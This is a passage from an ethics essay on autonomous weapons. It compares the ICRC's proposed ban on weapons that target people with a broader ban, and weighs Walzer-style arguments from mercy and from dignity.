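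The position of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is closer to the Vatican's. In October 2023 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that people must not cross. The ICRC's proposed ban covers autonomous weapons that target people, but not all those that target tanks.

That distinction fits the argument from mercy better than a complete ban would. A gunner who fires at a tank from two miles away seldom sees the crew, so a machine that replaces him removes few chances to spare them. The men in Walzer's stories were all on foot and in plain sight. But a tank's crew have as much dignity as those men did, so anyone who argues from dignity has a reason to want the ban to cover tanks too.
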